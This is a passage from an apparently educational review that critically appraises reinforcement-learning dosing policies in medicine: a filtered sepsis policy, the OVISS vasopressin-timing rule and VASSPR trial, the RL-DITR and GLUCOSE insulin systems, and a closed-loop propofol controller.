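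The filter changed about 21% of decisions. If these changes were independent of each other, only about one patient in ten would go through ten steps without a changed dose. The filtered system is therefore a substantially different policy, and its survival rate has to be estimated separately. The reported survival rate of 78.4% is for the policy trained with constraints, before the filter was applied. It comes from ICU-Sepsis, a simulated benchmark built from the same Boston database as the AI Clinician. In the 2018 study, 81.1% of the real patients from that database were alive after 90 days. The two groups may differ, but the simulated figure gives no reason to think that the policy would do better than doctors.

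A low violation rate mostly shows that the filter works as programmed. Whether the filter protects patients depends on its constraints, which the researchers based on their reading of a guideline. Guidelines are a sensible starting point because many specialists have reviewed the evidence behind them. But they describe what is best for patients in general, and systems like the AI Clinician were built because the best dose may differ between patients. A filter that required a vasopressor whenever blood pressure fell below 65 would correct a policy that neglected patients in shock, but it would also overrule one that had correctly learned that some patients do better without the drug.

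Researchers could compare patients whose doctors kept to the constraints with patients whose doctors broke them, but confounding would affect this comparison too, since doctors often depart from guidelines when a patient is unusual. A randomised trial could compare the policy with the filter, the policy without it, and ordinary care. Good results on past records don't replace such a trial. Festor and colleagues give the example of an alert system for kidney injury that performed well on past data but made outcomes worse when hospitals used it.

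## When to start vasopressin, and whether a policy transfers between hospitals

The AI Clinician chose among 25 dose combinations, so very few patients had received exactly the treatment it recommended. A later study, OVISS, addressed a much narrower decision, when to start vasopressin in septic shock, in which sepsis makes blood pressure dangerously low. Doctors first give the vasopressor norepinephrine. If blood pressure stays too low, they can add vasopressin, a hormone that also narrows the blood vessels. The 2021 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines set no threshold for adding it, though according to Medscape's *Vasopressin May Promote Lower Mortality in Septic Shock*, their authors usually do so at a norepinephrine dose of 0.25 to 0.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute (µg/kg/min). In the OVISS paper, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues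 (2025) used reinforcement learning to find a better rule.

### One decision an hour

The team trained its policy on the records of 3,608 patients from five California hospitals, divided into one-hour steps for up to 120 hours. The state included fixed facts such as age and other illnesses, and 14 measurements that changed over time. These included blood pressure, the norepinephrine dose, lactate (which builds up when tissues lack oxygen) and the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24. Each hour, the policy could start vasopressin or wait, but it did not set the dose or determine when to stop the drug.

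The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an independent appraisal of the study, lists the rewards:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Patient survives the hour | +1 |
| SOFA score falls over the next six hours | +3 |
| Lactate falls over the next six hours | +1 |
| Low blood pressure rises to at least 65 within four hours | +1 |
| Norepinephrine dose falls over the next four hours | +1 |
| Patient dies | −20 |

The learning algorithm, fitted Q-iteration, estimates the value of each action a in each state s from the target

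r + 0.99 max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward and s′ is the state an hour later. It fits a function Q to these targets, recalculates the targets with the new Q, and repeats. Suppose starting vasopressin now is worth 30 points. If waiting earns 1 point and the best choice an hour later is worth 31, waiting is worth 1 + 0.99 × 31 = 31.7, so the policy waits. If the best later choice is worth only 29, waiting is worth 29.7 and the policy starts the drug.

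The point for each hour of survival favours a slow recovery over a quick one, because a patient's record ends on recovery from shock. A patient who recovers after 24 hours collects 21 discounted points for survival, while one who is still in shock after 120 hours collects 70. A patient who dies after 44 hours scores about 23, even with the penalty for death. The points for improving organs and falling doses partly offset this effect.

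### Why a yes-or-no decision is easier to evaluate

Vasopressin is started only once, so each patient's treatment is defined by the hour it began, or by the fact that it never did. This gives 121 possible treatments over 120 hours, whereas the AI Clinician, with 25 possible doses at each of 18 steps, has about 10²⁵ possible sequences.

Complete matches between doctors and policy are therefore much more common. Kalimouttou and colleagues tested the rule on 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals. They report that the rule recommended vasopressin for 2,362 patients whose doctors also gave it at some point, and that 338 of these received it in exactly the recommended hour. If all the paper's counts refer to the same patients, about 500 more neither received vasopressin nor had it recommended. That would make roughly 850 complete matches, whereas the earlier calculation for the AI Clinician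 gave an expected 0.1.

The same counts imply that doctors never gave vasopressin to about 6,500 patients for whom the rule recommended it. The estimate of what the drug would have done for them depends on the much smaller number of similar patients who received it. The Bottom Line points out that fitted Q-iteration can also favour an action that doctors never took in a given state. The OVISS version had no penalty for this, whereas the AI Clinician at least excluded rarely used treatments.

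### How the rule differed from practice

The table compares the rule with what doctors did in the three outside datasets. Doses and times are medians, and the percentages are calculated from the patient counts.

| Dataset | Given vasopressin, doctors | Given vasopressin, rule | Norepinephrine dose at start, doctors | Norepinephrine dose at start, rule | Hours after onset, doctors | Hours after onset, rule |
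|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Boston hospital (3,056 patients) | 49% | 87% | 0.28 | 0.16 | 4 | 5 |
| 208 hospitals across the US (910) | 20% | 89% | 0.68 | 0.35 | 6 | 3 |
| 18 hospitals in Pennsylvania (6,251) | 24% | 87% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 6 | 4 |
| All three | 31% | 87% | 0.37 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 |

The largest difference is in how many patients get the drug. This also affects the other columns, because their medians cover 3,186 patients for the doctors and 8,884 for the rule. The extra patients tend to be less ill, so the rule would have a lower median dose even if it started the drug at the same moment as the doctors in every patient they treated.

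### Lower mortality and its possible causes

In hours when the doctors' decision agreed with the rule, patients had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). About 41% of the patients in the outside datasets died in hospital. Applying the odds ratio to that figure would lower it to 36%.

Kalimouttou and colleagues adjusted for confounding by giving more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their recorded condition. They repeated this for every hour, because a patient's condition and treatment affect each other.

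Weighting cannot balance what the records leave out. The E-value measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the whole association. For a risk ratio R above 1, it is

E = R + √(R(R − 1))

When deaths are common, the square root of the odds ratio is a reasonable estimate of the risk ratio. That gives √0.81 = 0.90, so R = 1/0.90 = 1.11 and E = 1.46, the value in the paper. An unrecorded factor could account for the result if it was 1.46 times as common among patients treated according to the rule and cut the risk of death by the same ratio. A ratio of about 1.27 would be enough for the interval to include no effect. The paper describes a factor that makes both agreement with the rule and death more likely, but such a factor would hide a benefit rather than create the appearance of one.

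Factors of this strength are easy to imagine. For example, the data do not include when surgeons drained an abscess. Doctors may also withhold a second vasopressor from a patient they expect to die. Since the rule recommends vasopressin for nearly everyone, that patient counts as a case in which the doctors disagreed with the rule and the patient died. Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that an early start may be a sign of a more attentive team. Confounding can also make the rule look worse, because patients who recover quickly on norepinephrine alone often count as disagreements too.

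The researchers ran two tests for hidden bias. In the first, they checked whether agreement with the rule predicted if a patient died in an odd or an even hour. As expected, it did not, but this test would not reveal confounding by severity, because sicker patients are no more likely to die in an odd hour. In the second, they replaced the rule with "start two hours after shock begins" and found no benefit. This is better evidence against hidden bias, because patients of attentive clinical teams might be expected to do better under that rule too.

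Other plausible rules can also appear to save lives. De Nadal (2026), in *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, studied 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin at 0.25 µg/kg/min and not before. Mortality was 30.6% when doctors followed the protocol and 52.6% when they did not, a larger difference than in OVISS. Among 19 patients who got the drug earlier than the protocol allowed, 47% developed an irregular heartbeat (atrial fibrillation), compared with 13% of 38 who got it late or not at all. These groups are too small for firm conclusions, but OVISS did not report such side effects, and its rule often starts vasopressin below 0.25.

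The OVISS result also depended on design choices. It was no longer statistically significant when the team used two-hour steps or gave the parts of the reward equal weight. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 and its interval included 1. The lower factor reduces the penalty for a death 48 hours ahead from 12.3 points to 1.7, and it is reasonable for a rule that nearly ignores later deaths to do worse. The sensitivity to step length is harder to justify, because a real benefit should not disappear when doctors review the decision every two hours.

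### VASST and VANISH

Randomised trials avoid confounding, but the two best-known trials of vasopressin did not test when to start it. VASST, published in 2008, compared norepinephrine alone with norepinephrine plus low-dose vasopressin in 778 patients with septic shock. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*, a review, reports no survival benefit overall. Among patients who needed less than 15 micrograms of norepinephrine per minute, 26.5% of the vasopressin group died within 28 days, compared with 35.7% of those given norepinephrine alone.

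For a person weighing 75 kg, 15 micrograms per minute is 0.20 µg/kg/min, the median dose at which the OVISS rule starts vasopressin. The subgroup result therefore fits the rule, but chance could explain it, because the evidence that the drug's effect differed between milder and more severe shock was weak (P = 0.10). Patients also started the study drug an average of 11.9 hours after qualifying for the trial, according to NEJM Clinician, while the rule typically starts vasopressin 4 hours after the onset of shock.

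VANISH compared vasopressin with norepinephrine as the first drug, with 204 patients in each group, but 85% were already on norepinephrine. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* gives their median norepinephrine dose as about 0.16 µg/kg/min, so patients in the vasopressin group started vasopressin about as early as they would under the OVISS rule. Mortality did not differ significantly, though fewer patients on vasopressin needed dialysis or similar kidney support.

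Neither trial could have confirmed or refuted the rule. A trial would need about 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 41% to 36%. The trials also assigned patients to a drug, whereas the rule sets when each patient starts vasopressin. Medscape describes a third trial, published only as an abstract, in which mortality among 387 patients on low doses of norepinephrine was lower with vasopressin (34.0% against 42.3%, P = 0.03). But those percentages give a P value of about 0.09 if the two groups were the same size.

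*ABC'S of AI*, a guide for doctors reading AI studies, uses OVISS as its example and cites pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs. The pooled risk ratio for death is 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. A fall from 41% to 36% is a ratio of 0.88, just inside the interval. The guide calls for caution because OVISS found a larger benefit than doctors would expect from the trials.

### A randomised test of starting earlier

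A larger trial, VASSPR, has since tested timing directly. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes how 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho switched every month between two strategies. Nurses started vasopressin when other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine under one strategy and 0.4 under the other. Doctors could depart from either strategy. The monthly switching balances differences between hospitals and seasons, which the three-morning traffic experiment on Interstate 24 could not do.

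The results appeared in October 2026. HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026) reports that, among 3,959 patients, 31.8% of those under the lower threshold died within 28 days, compared with 33.0% of those under the higher one. The median dose of other vasopressors before vasopressin was 0.14 in one group and 0.34 in the other. These doses are close to the OVISS medians of 0.20 for the rule and 0.37 for doctors.

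A rough calculation that assumes equal groups and independent patients gives a 95% interval from 4.1 fewer deaths per 100 patients to 1.7 more. Lead investigator Ithan Peltan concludes in Europa Press' *Administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* that waiting is safe. That is a reasonable reading of the main result, but the interval also includes a worthwhile benefit from starting early. The trial also changed treatment less than the OVISS rule would. Among the patients most likely to be affected, 68% received vasopressin under the lower threshold and 43% under the higher one, whereas the rule would raise the share of all patients receiving it from 31% to 87%.

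VASSPR is therefore evidence against the simplest lesson from OVISS, that doctors should generally start vasopressin earlier. The rule could still be right if its benefit comes from choosing the right moment for each patient, but OVISS does not show this either. OVISS compared the rule with three simple alternatives: lactate above 4, norepinephrine above 0.7, and low blood pressure more than 12 hours after shock began. All three start vasopressin late in most patients. A comparison with a fixed, low norepinephrine threshold, such as 0.1 or 0.2 µg/kg/min, would have shown whether the patient-specific timing added anything. The results were also neutral among patients for whom the rule never recommended vasopressin, so there is no sign that the rule can identify patients who are better off without it.

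No registered trial appears to test the rule itself. The researchers plan to introduce it in hospitals and then expand nationally, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*. A pilot at the Cleveland Clinic uses computer alerts to prompt doctors to start vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of either 10–20 or 20–35 micrograms per minute (Veeva's *Early versus late adjunctive vasopressin in septic shock*). It was still recruiting in March 2026, with a target of 300 patients. It mainly tests whether the alerts lead the two groups to start vasopressin at different times, so it won't settle how timing affects mortality.

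A trial of the rule would be feasible. About 3,000 patients would be enough to detect the effect that OVISS suggests, and VASSPR enrolled more than that in 18 months. Hospitals could alternate between the rule and a fixed threshold in the same way.

### Moving the rule to another hospital

A policy can fail in a new hospital because the same input can measure something different there. Time since shock began was one of the four inputs that most influenced the OVISS rule. The Boston data and the set from 208 hospitals cover only intensive care, while the Pennsylvania data cover patients wherever they received critical care. If a patient spends six hours in shock in an emergency department, a record that begins in intensive care can show the shock as new. The rule may then recommend waiting, when with the full record it would have recommended starting vasopressin hours earlier.

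Other inputs differ as well. At the onset of shock, 57% of the Pennsylvania patients were recorded as being on a ventilator, compared with 1% of those in Boston. The gap is so wide that it probably reflects differences in how hospitals record ventilation as well as in how they use it. The norepinephrine dose can also be ambiguous. The VASSPR hospitals measure it by the weight of the active drug, but some other hospitals use the weight of the salt that contains it, which is about twice as much. Mistaking one measure for the other would make a policy's estimate of the severity of shock wrong.

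The doctors' habits also affect what the policy learns. California doctors started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.14 µg/kg/min, and Pennsylvania doctors at 0.60. In the outside datasets, the policy would start it at a median of 0.20, which is much earlier than the Pennsylvania doctors did but slightly later than the Californians. Part of its advice may be Californian practice applied elsewhere, although it would give vasopressin to far more patients than the 25% who received it in the training data.

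An evaluation can fail to transfer even if the policy works. Off-policy evaluation requires the probability that local doctors would have taken each action. If doctors in one hospital start vasopressin in 20% of patients in a given state, a patient whose treatment matches the policy gets a weight of 5. If doctors in another hospital start it in 4%, the weight should be 25, so reusing the first hospital's figures would give the wrong answer. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* warns that changes in practice over time cause similar problems.

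The OVISS results from California are inconclusive. Among 628 patients kept out of training, the rule's estimated reward was 15 points above the doctors', with an interval from −48 to 129. In the combined validation data, the difference was 31 points, with an interval from 15 to 52. A smaller benefit in California, where the rule was developed, would be strange, but the California interval is wide enough to include both 31 and zero. An interval entirely below zero, such as −40 to −10, would have been evidence that the rule was worse than the doctors. Only 151 of the 628 patients received vasopressin, and if they matched the rule as often as treated patients elsewhere, about 16 got it in the recommended hour.

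Agreement between hospitals can make a biased result look reliable. Kalimouttou and colleagues found a similar association with mortality in all three outside datasets, so chance or a peculiarity of one hospital is an unlikely explanation. But if doctors in Boston and Pennsylvania both withhold vasopressin from patients they expect to die, the data from both places will have the same bias. Adding more American hospitals would then narrow the interval around the estimate without removing the bias.

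## Insulin and propofol dosing: from virtual patients to people

Insulin treatment is easier to simulate than sepsis, because physiologists have fairly good equations for how insulin lowers blood glucose. A learned policy can therefore make its worst mistakes on virtual patients. The margin for error in dosing is narrow. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages organs over the years, and too much causes hypoglycaemia, low blood glucose that can make a person unconscious within hours and can kill. Most studies aim to keep glucose between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L (70 and 180 mg/dL) and report time in range, the share of time it stays there.

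### The UVA/Padova simulator

People with type 1 diabetes produce almost no insulin. Many wear a glucose sensor and an insulin pump, linked by a program called a closed-loop controller that adjusts the dose every few minutes. To test such programs, researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padua wrote the UVA/Padova simulator. Its equations describe how glucose enters the blood after a meal, how insulin spreads from under the skin, and how insulin lowers glucose. Each virtual patient has its own values for quantities such as sensitivity to insulin. In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of closed-loop controllers, but not for trials on people.

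The 2008 version left out exercise, illness and stress, and a virtual patient's sensitivity to insulin stayed the same all day. A policy could therefore do well in the simulator without ever having dosed a patient who went running afterwards.

Even the simulated task is difficult, because insulin acts slowly. Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, write that rapid-acting insulin starts to work after 10 to 15 minutes and peaks after one to two hours. Suppose a patient's glucose is 12 mmol/L, the target is 6, and each unit of insulin eventually lowers glucose by 2. The right dose is 3 units. If the controller gives that dose, measures 11.5 half an hour later and repeats the calculation, it gives another 2.75 units. Together the two doses are enough to lower glucose to 0.5 mmol/L, which could be fatal. The state in the MDP must therefore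 include recent doses as well as current glucose.

Meals add another delay. Most commercial systems rely on users to announce what they are about to eat. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 69 studies of algorithms designed to work without announcements. The algorithms typically took 25 to 40 minutes to detect a meal, and glucose was in the target range 65% to 89% of the time. Much of the evidence came from simulation.

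*A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026) points out that deep reinforcement learning does not need a physiological model because it learns by trial and error. Since trial and error is acceptable only on virtual patients, developers usually restrict what the learned policy may do. The 2026 controller combines the policy with a safety limiter and with model predictive control, a conventional method that uses equations to forecast glucose and picks the dose with the best forecast. The algorithm in *Model-Free Machine Learning in Biomedicine* (Daskalaki, Diem and Mougiakakou, 2016) adjusts only the daily background rate of insulin and the dose per gram of carbohydrate. The Interstate 24 policy similarly adjusted only the settings of a cruise control.

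### What time in range can hide

Time in range does not distinguish high glucose from low glucose, which is usually the more urgent danger. Taku, Gupta and Singhal (2026), in *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, trained a policy on recordings from 12 people instead of a simulator. They report a time in range of 64% and an average glucose of 4.4 mmol/L, and describe the regulation as effective. But 4.4 is barely above the lower limit. If both figures describe the same readings, at least 21% of the readings must have been below 3.9, because a larger share of high readings would have raised the average. (This assumes no reading below 2.2, the lowest value that the paper does not treat as an outlier.)

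Tests on people show much less time at low glucose. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues describe a pilot study in which people used a neural-network controller and an established model predictive controller in random order. Glucose was below 3.9 mmol/L for 1.9% of the time with the network and 1.8% with the conventional controller. It was in the target range for 86.1% of the time with the network and 87.5% with the conventional controller. The network needed one-sixth of the computation.

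Such results do not show that reinforcement learning is safe for insulin. Developers can train a network to reproduce the doses of a conventional controller, as the ACAS Xu networks reproduce a table. A good copy would give nearly the same results with less computation, and its safety would come from the original controller. A policy that learns its own doses from rewards needs separate evidence of safety.

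### RL-DITR: a virtual patient learned from records

People with type 2 diabetes still produce some insulin but respond to it poorly, and many need insulin injections. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents RL-DITR, a system that recommends doses for these patients in hospital. Its virtual patient is a neural network rather than a set of physiological equations. The team trained the network on the records of 12,981 patients from two hospitals in Shanghai, covering 119,941 days of treatment. Each day has seven time steps: before and after each meal, and at bedtime.

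The system plans a day's treatment as follows:

1. One network compresses the patient's history, including laboratory results, glucose readings and earlier doses, into a list of numbers that serves as the state.
2. The policy proposes a dose.
3. The patient model predicts the next state, the glucose level and the reward.
4. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has planned seven steps. It keeps the ten most promising plans at each step and finally recommends the one with the highest predicted value.

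The reward for a glucose level b, in mg/dL, is

r = 1 − 10 [1.509 ((ln b)^1.084 − 5.381)]² / 7.75

but never less than −1, and it is always −1 when b is below 70. (The paper prints the formula with a bracket missing, which would make the reward −1 at every glucose level.) In mmol/L, the reward is highest at about 6.2, falls to zero at 10.0, and reaches −1 at about 12.1. A reading of 3.8 therefore costs the policy exactly as much as a life-threatening 1.5, and as much as a reading of 13, which is rarely an emergency.

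Training gives equal weight to three aims: the policy should favour doses that were followed by high rewards in the records, earn high rewards from the patient model, and stay close to the doses clinicians gave. The last aim is the main protection against flaws in the patient model, which is unreliable for doses that clinicians rarely used. Even for ordinary treatment, the model's glucose predictions were wrong by 2.1 mmol/L on average in the internal test and 2.3 mmol/L in the external one, so a patient with a predicted glucose of 6.0 mmol/L could easily have a true level below 3.9.

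The only fixed limits on a dose are a minimum of 1 unit and a maximum of 40. The maximum would not protect a patient who needs 6 units if the system recommended 30, so safety depends on the doctor, who sees each recommendation and can accept or reject it.

### Tests of RL-DITR before the trial

On past records, RL-DITR's doses differed from the clinicians' by an average of 1.10 units in the internal test and 1.20 in the external one. These figures only measure how closely the system imitates clinicians, since copying every dose, mistakes included, would give an error of zero. The paper's summary nevertheless presents the 1.10 figure as evidence of superior dosing.

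Wang and colleagues also found that patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones had the best glucose control. Confounding could explain this, as it could explain the similar finding for the AI Clinician. Patients with stable glucose are easier to treat, so the system's recommendations tend to match the doctor's doses for them.

The next test instead used as its reference the doses that three specialists agreed were best for 40 patients. The team compared these with the doses chosen by RL-DITR and by 15 physicians. RL-DITR's average error was 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians, 1.27 for those with four to seven years' experience, and 0.95 for senior physicians. RL-DITR therefore agreed with the specialists more closely than most of the physicians did, but the test does not show how any of these doses would have affected a patient.

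At another hospital, specialists compared RL-DITR's plans with those of the treating doctors without knowing which was which. They preferred the system's plan 64% of the time, and 66% when they repeated the review at least two weeks later.

The team then connected the system to a working hospital's records, and endocrinologists judged 40 of its plans at the bedside. They reviewed the plans again after working with the system for at least two weeks, and the share they would adopt rose to 77.5%. Because the plans were the same, the rise probably reflects greater trust rather than better doses. Trust makes a good system more useful, but it also makes the doctors' review less likely to catch a bad dose.

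### The 16-patient trial

From June to October 2022, 16 patients in Shanghai received insulin doses recommended by RL-DITR for up to five days. They ate standard hospital meals, had no scheduled exercise and kept their other diabetes drugs unchanged. Doctors confirmed the doses twice a day and adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. The table compares the first and last 24 hours.

| Measure | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
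|---|---|---|
| Average finger-prick glucose | 11.1 mmol/L | 8.6 mmol/L |
| Time in range | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time above 13.9 mmol/L | 10.6% | 0.9% |
| Time below 3.9 mmol/L | 1.2% | 1.3% |

Glucose fell substantially, time at low glucose levels did not increase, and no patient had severe hypoglycaemia. With only 16 patients, however, the true rate of severe hypoglycaemia could be as high as 17% of patients (the upper 95% confidence limit, from the exact form of the rule of three).

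The trial had no control group, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from RL-DITR. Regular meals and close attention from specialists would probably lower glucose under any sensible dosing method. To decide how many patients they needed, the researchers used published studies and earlier patients at the same hospital to estimate that clinicians adjusting insulin would lower glucose by 2.5 mmol/L from a starting level of 11. In the trial, glucose fell by the same amount, from 11.1 to 8.6, so RL-DITR did about as well as the researchers would have expected from doctors without it.

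The result is also harder to interpret because the doctors rejected about one recommendation in ten. If those were the dangerous ones, hypoglycaemia would have been more common with a pump that carried out every recommendation.

Wang and colleagues call for a large randomised trial at several hospitals. If patients' average glucose varies about as much as the last-day figures did (a standard deviation of 2.4 mmol/L), such a trial would need about 360 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.5 mmol/L over ordinary care. A trial to detect a difference in severe hypoglycaemia would need more patients, because severe hypoglycaemia is rare.

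### GLUCOSE: insulin after heart surgery

Glucose often rises after heart surgery, even in patients without diabetes. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents GLUCOSE, a model that recommends an insulin dose every hour for the first day. The team trained it on data from 5,228 patients at a Boston hospital, then tested it on data from another 920 patients there and 649 from a database of 208 American hospitals. No patient in the study received insulin based on its recommendations.

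GLUCOSE uses conservative Q-learning, a form of offline reinforcement learning that lowers the estimated value of doses clinicians rarely gave in similar situations. It also estimates the whole range of rewards that may follow a dose, not just the average. Suppose one dose always earns a reward of 0, and another earns 0.2 in five cases out of six but causes hypoglycaemia, with a reward of −1, in the sixth. Both average 0, so an ordinary learner would rate them equally. GLUCOSE can represent the difference, but Desman and colleagues describe no rule that would make it choose the safer dose.

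The strictest safeguard is a cap of 10 units an hour. Only 2.29% of the doses in the Boston data exceeded it, and the researchers want a doctor to decide when a patient needs more. A penalty of 0.001 times the square of the dose also discourages large doses, but it reaches only 0.1 at 10 units.

The main reward is highest, at 0.2, when glucose is between 7.8 and 10.0 mmol/L. It falls to −1 below 3.9 and at about 12.2 or above. A glucose of 5.6, which is normal in a healthy person, earns about −0.49, the same as 11.3. The policy therefore learns to give less insulin than clinicians did when glucose is below 10.0. This is a reasonable way to avoid hypoglycaemia in very ill patients, but it affects the comparison with clinicians, who lose points whenever they aim for glucose below the range the designers chose.

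In an off-policy evaluation, GLUCOSE had an estimated return of 0.0 in the Boston test patients, compared with −1.29 for the clinicians. In the other hospitals, the figures were −0.63 and −1.02, so the advantage shrank from 1.29 to 0.39. One likely reason is that the team, like the AI Clinician's developers, kept the best of many models, choosing from 200 the one that did best on the Boston test patients. The external result is therefore more trustworthy. The external group is a small part of the available data, because the team had to exclude 4,838 other patients whose records did not show their exact doses.

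### What GLUCOSE's error means

In the main comparison with clinicians, GLUCOSE had an average error of 0.9 units an hour and the clinicians 1.97. Error here means the difference from the average dose recommended by two senior endocrinologists, who reviewed the records of 10 patients from Boston and 10 from the other hospitals. The endocrinologists could see each patient's whole first day, including the doses given and what happened afterwards, while GLUCOSE had only the information available at each hour.

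Desman and colleagues then asked six other clinicians, who could also see the whole record, to choose doses for the same patients. The table shows how far everyone's doses were from the endocrinologists', in units per hour.

| Source of the doses | Boston patients | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| GLUCOSE | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| Clinicians who treated the patients | 1.97 | 2.24 |
| Senior intensive care doctors, with hindsight | 0.82 | 1.58 |
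| Junior intensive care doctors, with hindsight | 1.15 | 2.15 |
| Nurse practitioners, with hindsight | 1.23 | 2.28 |

GLUCOSE did clearly better than the treating clinicians in Boston, and the comparison is fair in that neither had access to future data. Its differences from the other three groups were not statistically significant. With only ten patients in each column, one unusual patient could change the ranking.

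The errors outside Boston are large compared with the doses. The average dose in the Boston data was 2.2 units an hour. If the endocrinologists recommended about the same average dose, a policy that never gave any insulin would have an average error of about 2.2, only slightly worse than GLUCOSE's 1.90.

Average error is also a poor measure of safety. A policy that gives 1 unit too little every hour for ten hours has the same average error as one that is right for nine hours and gives 10 units too many in the tenth. The first leaves glucose somewhat high, but the second could cause severe hypoglycaemia. Two other intensive care doctors rated the risk of hypoglycaemia without knowing who had chosen the doses, and GLUCOSE scored at least as well as the human clinicians. These ratings are more relevant to safety than the average error, but they are still predictions about patients who never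 received the doses.

Desman and colleagues propose running GLUCOSE silently in hospitals first and then holding a prospective trial.

### A learned controller that gave propofol directly

The doctors using RL-DITR decided whether to follow each recommendation. In a much earlier experiment, a learned controller operated the drug pump directly. *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia* (Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues, 2014) describes how it kept 15 healthy volunteers unconscious with propofol, a short-acting anaesthetic. Too little propofol risks waking the patient, and too much can weaken breathing and lower blood pressure. The controller can deepen unconsciousness by giving more of the drug, but it can lighten unconsciousness only by stopping the pump and waiting for the drug to wear off.

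The controller used the bispectral index (BIS), which a monitor calculates from the electrical activity of the brain. A BIS of 100 corresponds to normal wakefulness and 0 to no detectable activity. Every five seconds, the controller compared a smoothed BIS with its target, checked whether the gap was growing, and chose one of 15 infusion rates. The reward was minus the size of the gap, so the penalty for being 10 points too deep was the same as for being 10 points too light.

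The team trained the controller on a simulated 21-year-old man through 50 million sessions, which took about a week. Equations described how propofol moves between the blood and other tissues, and a small neural network converted its concentration into a BIS value. The speed at which the drug reached the brain varied randomly by up to 25%, so the controller could not rely on exact timing.

Moore and colleagues then tested the controller on 1,000 simulated patients of different ages, sizes and sensitivities, with random disturbances that imitated surgery. The controller kept BIS within 5 points of the target 82% of the time, just above their goal of 80%. But these patients followed the same basic equations as the training patient, so the test could not reveal errors in those equations. This limitation is common. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* reports that most patient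 models for closed-loop anaesthesia come from existing equations of this kind.

In pilot tests on people, BIS swung above and below the target, which the team attributed to noise, smoothing and the delay before propofol takes effect. This delay can exceed two minutes. The controller's inputs did not include the propofol it had already given, so, as in the insulin example, it could repeat a dose before the last one had taken effect. The team reduced the swings by replacing the exact values given to the controller with degrees of membership in gradual categories, such as "near the target" and "above the target".

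### Results in the volunteers

Each volunteer spent about half an hour at a BIS target of 40 and half an hour at 60. Midway through each period, the team applied a painful electrical stimulus to the thigh to imitate surgery. The figures below are calculated from the individual results that Moore and colleagues report.

| Measure | Target 60 | Target 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of time within 5 points of the target | 84% | 64% |
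| Lowest and highest volunteer | 60% and 98% | 28% and 84% |
| Volunteers who reached the 80% goal | 10 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

The controller did about as well at 60 as it had in simulation, but much worse at the deeper target of 40. Moore and colleagues describe those results as narrowly missing their goals, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 64%. Two sessions had problems that the simulator had not included. The worst result came from a volunteer who coughed heavily and later admitted to having a cold. In the other session, someone set up the syringe pump incorrectly after changing the syringe, and the period at 40 lasted only 17 minutes.

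Most of the protection came from the setting. The volunteers were healthy, had fasted for at least six hours and lay in an operating room with standard monitoring of their vital signs. An ethics board had approved the protocol, and an anaesthetist started the controller. The controller could choose only from fixed rates, up to 60 milligrams of propofol a minute. That limit prevents a sudden enormous dose, but a controller that stayed at the top rate could still cause a slow overdose.

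The experiment shows that a policy trained entirely in simulation can control a drug in people for an hour under close supervision, but it is weak evidence that the policy would work in surgery. The volunteers' average age was 21, the same as that of the simulated patient used in training, while many surgical patients are old or ill and receive several drugs at once. A thigh stimulus is also a much simpler disturbance than an operation.

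*Evaluation of Closed-loop TIVA Propofol, Sufentanil and Ketamine Guided by BIS Monitor* (2013), a trial registration, describes a more demanding test, which compares anaesthesia given by a reinforcement learning controller with anaesthesia that a doctor adjusts by hand. Its outcomes include nausea, pain and time in the recovery unit. Later research has mostly used simulations. *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning* lists three studies of reinforcement learning for anaesthesia from 2023 to 2025, and all three used simulated patients.
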